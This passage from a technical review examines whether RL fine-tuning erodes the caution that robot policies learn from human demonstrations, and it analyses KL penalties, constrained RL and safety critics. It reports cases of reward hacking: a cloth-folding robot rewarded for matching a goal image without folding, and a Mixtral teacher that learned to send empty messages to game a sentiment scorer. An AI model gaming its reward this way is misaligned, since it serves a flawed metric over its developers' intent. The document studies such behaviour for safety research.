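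Robot developers report a more sudden problem, which *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls "initial unlearning". Before the robot practices, its value function is often trained to underestimate how good actions are, to avoid overconfidence about anything missing from the data. New experience then makes some actions look much better by comparison, so the policy drifts away from what it had learned, and its success rate collapses on the task it was trained for. *FORCE* reduces the problem by letting the policy collect some attempts and correcting the value function before changing the policy.

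Unlike with VPT, the affected skill here is the one the robot is practicing. If success collapses and then recovers, the reward has restored what the task needs. It would not restore a safety habit that disappeared during the collapse and didn't affect success.

### Gaps in the reward

Fine-tuning can also make a robot worse by its developers' standards when the reward function rewards something they didn't intend. For example, Verghese and Atkeson's cloth-folding robot got much worse with practice because VIP rewarded it for matching the goal picture without folding the cloth. Forgetting and haste don't explain this decline well.

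Defining success better can fix this, as Amin and colleagues show. They set a shirt down in a position from which their policy often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. They report in the main text that this took no human corrections, but list 658 in an appendix. Folding a shirt with the collar up is largely a convention, and the robot learned to follow it reliably because someone had included it in the success criterion.

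In a similar experiment on safety, *SafeVLA-Bench* ran a simulated robot 1,600 times on tasks that involve moving a bowl. The robot completed the task in 1,577 attempts, but 202 of these were unsafe, nearly all because it pushed another object more than 5 mm. A reward for success alone would be the same for all 1,577 completed attempts.

They then tried several ways of using the safety labels. One was a simplified form of RECAP, which marked attempts as good or bad according to both success and safety. On new starting positions, the share of safe attempts went from 85.0% to 84.0%, so the marks didn't help. Another method trained the policy on 607 pairs of successful attempts. Both attempts in a pair began from the same starting position, but only one was safe, and the policy was trained to favor it. This raised the share of safe attempts to 90.8% on average over three training runs, while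 success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

The researchers trained the simplified RECAP only once and tested it in 200 attempts, which is too little to show that advantage marks work poorly in general. But the comparison suggests that adding safety to the labels may not be enough when unsafe successes are fairly rare. Comparing two successes directly makes it clearer which difference matters.

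### Safety scores of two fine-tuned policies

The same benchmark offers a rough check on whether ordinary RL fine-tuning makes robots less safe. It counts a simulated attempt as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, a bystander object moves more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees. It applies each limit only to tasks where it makes sense. Of the 18 policies it tests on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, two had RL fine-tuning. π-RL probably started from π0.5 or π0, and RIPT-VLA probably started from OpenVLA-OFT. The table compares them with the imitation-trained versions of these models, using 800 attempts for each policy.

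| Policy | Training | Success | Safe attempts | Unsafe successes | Severity of violations (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Imitation | 93.9% | 77.5% | 19.2% | 0.140 |
| π0.5 | Imitation | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% | 0.147 |
| π-RL | RL fine-tuning | 93.0% | 76.4% | 20.0% | 0.135 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation | 97.8% | 80.1% | 18.1% | 0.122 |
| RIPT-VLA | RL fine-tuning | 97.1% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 0.122 |

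These results show no large drop in safety. The fine-tuned policies were safe in 76.4% and 78.2% of attempts, one to two percentage points below where they likely started. With 800 attempts each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to four points. The violations were also no more severe.

In the tasks that vary the objects, π-RL exceeded the force limit in 12.0% of attempts, compared with 1.0% for π0.5 and 5.5% for π0, a difference that doesn't show in the averages. In the tasks that vary the layout, π-RL pushed bystander objects in 12.5% of attempts, compared with 23.5% for π0.5. With this many comparisons, a few large differences are likely to turn up by chance, but the increase in force would be worth testing again.

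The table is also a weak test of the worry that fine-tuning removes human caution. Neither fine-tuned policy succeeded more often than its likely starting point, so any improvement from the training doesn't appear in the success rates. The benchmark doesn't report how fast the robots worked, and its scenes contain no people. The imitation policies were also already unsafe in about a fifth of attempts, which left less human caution for fine-tuning to remove.

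A better test would run one policy from the same starting positions before and after fine-tuning. It would record success, contact forces, speed close to fragile objects, clearance from bystanders, and pauses before lifting. It should include some tasks not practiced during fine-tuning, to detect forgetting. A third set of runs could play the original policy's motions at the fine-tuned policy's speed, to separate the effects of speed from other changes in behavior. A good chance of detecting a fall in safety from 80% to 75% would require about 1,100 attempts per policy, which is practical in simulation but much less so on a real robot. None of the studies of π*0.6, HIL-SERL or their successors reports such a comparison.

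## Whether staying close to the human policy preserves caution

Developers who want a robot to keep the habits it learned from people during fine-tuning can penalize it for departing from them. A KL penalty of this kind kept OpenAI's Minecraft agent from forgetting skills it didn't yet need, and a similar penalty made simulated cars drive more considerately. Whether such a penalty would keep a robot careful depends on how much time the care takes and how well the developers know what people would do.

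### The objective and its solution

The penalty compares the new policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one trained by imitation. In a given situation $o$, the policy maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\,A(o,a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}$$

The first sum is the average advantage of the robot's actions. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy, measured in units called nats, and $\beta$ sets how much each nat costs. The best policy under this objective is

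$$\pi^*(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\,e^{A(o,a)/\beta}$$

so each action keeps its human probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its advantage. (In a task with many steps, the advantage also has to include the penalties still to come.) *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes the same result as a ratio between two options, which makes examples easy to calculate.

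Suppose that people put a glass down carelessly 5% of the time, that carelessness saves four seconds, and that each second is worth one point. A penalty of $\beta=4$ multiplies the odds of carelessness by $e^{4/4}$, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 5:95 to 13.6:95, so the robot is careless 12.5% of the time. That share would be 6% with a stronger penalty of $\beta=20$ and 74% with a weaker one of $\beta=1$. No value of $\beta$ brings it below the original 5%.

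Staying close to the human policy preserves conventions better than it preserves caution. If people stand glasses upside down 95% of the time and standing them rim up takes equally long, the two factors are equal and the share stays at 95%. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies language models that exploit flaws in their reward, proves this for any two acts with the same reward. But caution, unlike many conventions, takes extra time by definition, so a reward for speed always favors less cautious behavior.

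The formula also treats useful shortcuts and dangerous ones alike. If 5% of operators had found a safe way to save four seconds, the robot would use that shortcut 12.5% of the time too, and the penalty would keep it from doing so more often.

### When the reference moves

These figures assume that the human policy stays the reference throughout. Many RL algorithms also limit how far the policy can move from its previous version, mainly to keep training stable. If that is the only limit, the policy from each round becomes the reference for the next, and the factor of 2.72 applies again.

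| Rounds of training | Careless share, human policy as reference | Careless share, previous round as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 89% |

Three rounds with a moving reference have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty. The change in each round looks modest, so a developer who checks only the change since the last round could miss the total change.

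The difference between a fixed and a moving reference is clearest for very rare acts. If an act has a probability of one in a million under the reference and also saves four seconds, its probability rises to 2.7 in a million with a fixed reference. With a moving reference, it overtakes the careful act after 14 rounds. The robot might never try something so rare, and so never learn that it saves time, but during practice it would probably try an act that people perform once in a thousand attempts.

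π\*0.6 falls somewhere in between, since its reference mixes human demonstrations with the robot's own earlier attempts. Language-model developers sometimes have no fixed reference at all. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that they introduced the penalty to stop models from exploiting errors in the reward, but that some recent training methods omit it.

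### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers don't have the human policy itself, only a policy learned from recordings. The learned policy gives some probability to acts no person would choose, and a reward can raise that probability during fine-tuning. If the reference were the human policy itself, those acts would have a probability of zero, which no reward could raise.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a simple case, with a finite number of situations and actions. If $N(s)$ recorded steps show situation $s$, the operator took action $a$ in $N(s,a)$ of them, and there are $K$ possible actions, the cloned policy is

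$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+K}$$

Adding 1 to each action's count keeps every probability above zero, so the KL penalty stays finite. With ten possible actions and 50 recordings of a situation, an action nobody took still gets a probability of about 1.7%. In a situation nobody recorded, every action, including dropping the glass, gets 10%.

The paper proves that the divergence from the expert to the clone falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. But this divergence averages over what the expert does. Suppose the human expert never sweeps a vase off the shelf and the clone does so 1% of the time. The divergence from the expert to the clone is then only 0.01 nats, while the divergence from the clone to the expert is infinite. Staying close to the clone therefore doesn't guarantee staying close to the human expert's behavior.

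*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that better learning wouldn't remove the problem. The paper considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, favoring simpler ones. For any hypothesis $\nu$ that fits the recordings, there is another, $\nu'$, that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the lights going out. From then on, $\nu'$ predicts that the demonstrator will do whatever earns the most reward.

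No recording can tell the twins apart, because they have agreed about everything so far. The second is only less likely because it takes longer to describe. If its extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the weights satisfy

$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)}\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}$$

With 20 extra bits, the twin would have about a millionth of the weight. (A real program would need more than 20 bits, but "do whatever earns the most reward" is a short instruction.) The imitator has to give the twin's behavior that much weight, even if the demonstrators would never act that way.

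Ordinary sampling from the imitator would almost never produce this behavior, but reinforcement learning can select for it. Making a one-in-a-million behavior certain adds about 14 nats of divergence in total, however long the robot then continues. Only a tight limit on the total divergence over the robot's working life would prevent this.

More recordings hardly help. Although they rule out particular events as the trigger, Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

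The argument matters most if earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful. That is plausible for a robot rewarded only for speed, but less so for one whose reward also penalizes breakages and spills. No robot policy is an ideal reasoner, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real imitator has the same weakness.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

They used Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, to play both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher to raise that score. Mixtral's original predictions served as the reference. A fixed penalty for diverging from the reference was hard to tune because it either stopped the teacher from learning or became negligible once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy. The researchers therefore capped the teacher's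 divergence at 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum score each time. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them because they fit the pattern of the conversation, so continuing used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

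With a budget of 10 nats, the trained teacher can always do something that the reference does in only about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just said something like "I didn't want to bother you." So the trained teacher's behavior was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral's. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original teacher over the trained one 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

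The researchers say that these experiments do not directly validate the theory, because the language model and the training were too weak. The proof requires behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward, but silence was simple for other reasons. They kept three training runs with each budget, after discarding one that had learned too little. The results support the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behavior that an imitator hasn't ruled out.

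A robot could use up such a budget through small deviations, since an average divergence of 0.033 nats per step adds up to about 10 nats over a 300-step task. However, many robot policies receive only the current camera images, so they can't look back at their own actions and settle into a pattern, as the teacher did. Unusual behavior would add to their divergence at every step, unless an early action changed the scene enough to make the later ones look normal.

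### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

A cloned robot policy can also have the opposite fault and rule out too many actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied policies that output a mean action $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which sets how much the action may vary. Near the demonstrations, the standard deviation reflects how much the experts varied. Further away it should grow, because there is no evidence about what an expert would do, but in the paper's neural networks it shrank almost to zero.

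The KL penalty then becomes very large. For a single movement, it is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}-\frac12$$

If the robot's mean action differs from the reference by 0.1, the penalty term for that difference is 0.5 when $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.1 and 50 when it is 0.01. So the penalty is strongest where the reference is least reliable. If someone bumps a full cup in a way that no recording shows, a cloned policy may confidently predict that the arm should keep moving, and the penalty will discourage the robot from learning to stop and steady the cup.

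Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They tested it on a simulated hand opening a door, with 25 expert demonstrations. To isolate the effect of the uncertainty, they gave every reference policy the same mean actions, which by themselves opened the door about 80% of the time. With standard deviations from neural networks, the trained policies reached at most 20% success and then got worse. With standard deviations from the Gaussian process, they reached nearly 100%. Neither setting a minimum standard deviation nor averaging several networks solved the problem.

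This makes the penalty much better for learning to open doors, but it does so by loosening the penalty in unfamiliar situations, where the robot then follows the reward. Cohen and colleagues expect reward to lead to unhuman behavior in those situations. Rudner and colleagues measured task performance, not care, so their results don't show what the robot would do with a bumped cup if stopping to steady it took extra time. The robot's caution depends on the reward when the penalty is loose, though a tight penalty may keep it copying a bad guess.

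### Asking for help instead of guessing

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal avoids this choice by letting the robot decline to act. It uses Cohen and Hutter's imitator as the reference policy for reinforcement learning. This imitator underestimates the probability of every action, and the leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help.

The imitator keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ of the hypotheses that remain plausible after the recordings, where a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more of them. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

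$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\nu(a\mid h)$$

Suppose a robot is holding a glass when the lights go out, and two equally plausible hypotheses describe what its operator would do. Under one, she would stop 90% of the time and continue slowly 10% of the time. Under the other, she would stop 70% of the time, continue slowly 10% of the time, and let go 20% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two and gives letting go a probability of 10%, which fine-tuning could then increase. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, so it stops 70% of the time, continues slowly 10% of the time, and never lets go. It asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

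If the set contains the true description of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A KL penalty toward this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one toward the person. With a small enough $\alpha$, the true description stays in the set with high probability, so the penalty restores the support argument for a fine-tuned policy, while a penalty toward an ordinary clone can't.

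However, nobody can yet build it for a robot, because the exact calculation is intractable and, according to Cohen and colleagues, how to approximate it is an open question. An ensemble of imitators that uses the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the imitators might all overlook the same possibility. Rudner and colleagues' results with averaged networks are another reason for doubt.

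### Labeling what is unsafe

Even a perfect version of this imitator would only be about as careful as the demonstrators. To do better, a robot needs information about which acts are dangerous. If each careless placement has a labeled cost of 1, and $\lambda$ is the price the developers put on it, the solution becomes

$$\pi^*(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\,e^{(A(o,a)-\lambda c(o,a))/\beta}$$

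where $c$ is the cost. In the earlier example, a price of 4 cancels the four seconds saved and leaves carelessness at the human 5%. A price of 12 reduces it to 0.7%.

Constrained reinforcement learning sets the penalty weight $\lambda$ automatically. Developers choose a limit on the average cost, and training raises $\lambda$ when the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it when the robot is below the limit. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a robot that finds and picks up objects in simulated homes. The paper defined five kinds of hazard: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation adds 1 to the cost.

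The table gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt. FLaRe is an earlier method that fine-tunes with ordinary RL. Its second version uses reward shaping, which presumably means a fixed penalty for violations.

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, first image network | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
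| Imitation, second image network | 58.4%, cost 14.6 | 88.3%, cost 6.1 | 14.0%, cost 32.4 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with reward shaping | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Constrained RL | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Compared with FLaRe, constrained RL reduced the average safety cost by 84% and raised average success from 78% to 81%, so on these tasks improving safety didn't require lowering success. The imitation policies had learned from a planner's shortest paths, not from people, so they had no human caution to preserve. Still, on the combined task, ordinary fine-tuning made the robot much more successful but also more dangerous, perhaps partly because it reached more objects it could knock over.

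The limit applies to the average, so a robot can meet it and still occasionally do something dangerous. Tayal and Nambi (2026) try to address this in *ShieldVLA* with a safety critic, a network that estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. The policy trains on the task reward alone when the critic estimates that it can, and only to get back to safety when the critic estimates that it can't. If a glass were about to fall, for example, the robot would get no reward for finishing its task faster.

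The critic learns from labels that need little human work. Someone records whether anything unsafe happened in each attempt, and a vision-language model scores every frame on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Tayal and Nambi then calibrate the scores against the recorded outcomes.

Across five simulated environments, the reported safety cost was 57% lower than with constrained RL (pooling the costs in the results table gives 55%). The share of attempts that reached the goal without a violation rose by 13 percentage points, to about 50%. On one navigation task, using the same critic as an ordinary penalty reduced this share from 54% to 33%, so switching the reward off near danger evidently helped more than subtracting a penalty everywhere.

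Half of the attempts still failed or included a violation, and nobody has tested the method on a physical robot. Nothing in the method makes the robot keep more distance than the critic requires. People often leave extra room around a full cup because they might be wrong about how close is too close. Developers can add a safety margin, but they have to choose its size. The method also requires the robot to practice in nearly unsafe situations, which is hard to arrange when unsafe events are rare.

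Safety labels can also be combined with a reference policy, as in the preference training that raised the share of safe attempts in *SafeVLA-Bench* from 85.0% to 90.8%. Let $L(e)$ be the policy's error in reproducing the actions of attempt $e$, and $L_{\text{ref}}(e)$ the error of the original policy. For a safe success $e^+$ and an unsafe success $e^-$ from the same starting position, training minimizes

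$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,b\,[(L(e^+)-L_{\text{ref}}(e^+))-(L(e^-)-L_{\text{ref}}(e^-))]}\right)+\lambda L(e^+)$$

The constant $b$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The first part falls when the policy reproduces the safe attempt better, relative to the unsafe one, than the original policy did. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the policy able to reproduce the safe attempt. Both attempts come from the policy itself, so training makes it favor something it already does some of the time.

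Imitating a random selection of the safe successes raised safety only to 86.0%. Concentrating on the two most dangerous tasks raised it to 88.0%, but unsafe successes fell on one of those tasks and rose on the other. The preference results also varied, from 88.5% to 94.5% over the three training runs.

This method needs a safe attempt to compare with each unsafe one. From three starting positions on one task, the robot had unsafe successes but no safe ones in eight tries, so the researchers couldn't form any pairs. Human demonstrations would be a good way to supply the missing safe attempts. The researchers tested only one policy on one set of tasks. Nearly all the violations were objects pushed out of place, so it is unclear whether the method would teach a robot to grip gently.

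### Safety during training and at run time

Constrained RL needs safety violations to learn from, which are acceptable in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a video model to predict the results of a robot's actions, and trains the policy on the predicted safety costs. The policy can then learn from some mistakes without the robot making them, if the model predicts the damage correctly.

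Other developers leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions as it runs. *VLSA* (2025) argues that RL training provides only probabilistic safety, and adds a separate layer that enforces limits. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) makes the correction while the policy is still generating a motion, so the rest of the motion can adapt. On a set of cluttered tabletop tasks, π0.5 without any safety mechanism avoided collisions in 19% of attempts and completed the task in 51%. These rates rose to 78% and 68% with the separate layer, and to 83% and 82% with the built-in correction. The difference between the two methods suggests that a correction works better when the whole motion stays similar to what the policy learned. The limits cover obstacles that the robot can detect, and wouldn't stop it from squeezing a glass too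 hard.

Telling the robot to be safe is easier than any of this, but doesn't replace it. *SafeStage* (2026) added safety reminders to the instructions of four policies. A general reminder helped only slightly. A reminder written for the specific hazard made the robots succeed less often and act safely less often, and 73% of their remaining successes still broke a safety requirement.

### The limit on ability

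Safety labels only cover hazards that someone has thought to label. The five hazards in *SafeVLA*, for example, do not include a person walking into the room. For unlabeled hazards, staying close to the human policy may be the only protection, so its drawbacks matter.

However, a robot kept close to its reference policy can't become much better than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty for departing from a mediocre policy keeps the robot mediocre, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward. With a teleoperated reference, the penalty would preserve the slowness caused by the interface as well as the operator's care. With a strong penalty, HIL-SERL would probably have gained less speed over imitation.

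Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow performance somewhat better than a person's, but they accept that any KL penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could also limit superhuman ability. That limit matters little for a robot putting away glasses, but it would matter more for a surgical robot that could otherwise make safer movements than any surgeon.

Developers could reduce this drawback by strengthening the penalty only where care matters. In the glass example, $\beta=40$ near the shelf would hold carelessness to 5.5%, while a much lower value in empty air would let the arm speed up. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) already varies the penalty from one sample to the next when training image generators, because a strong penalty everywhere slows learning. It sets the strength according to the reward, but a robot's penalty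 would have to depend on the danger, so the robot would first have to detect a nearby glass, hot pan or child's hand.
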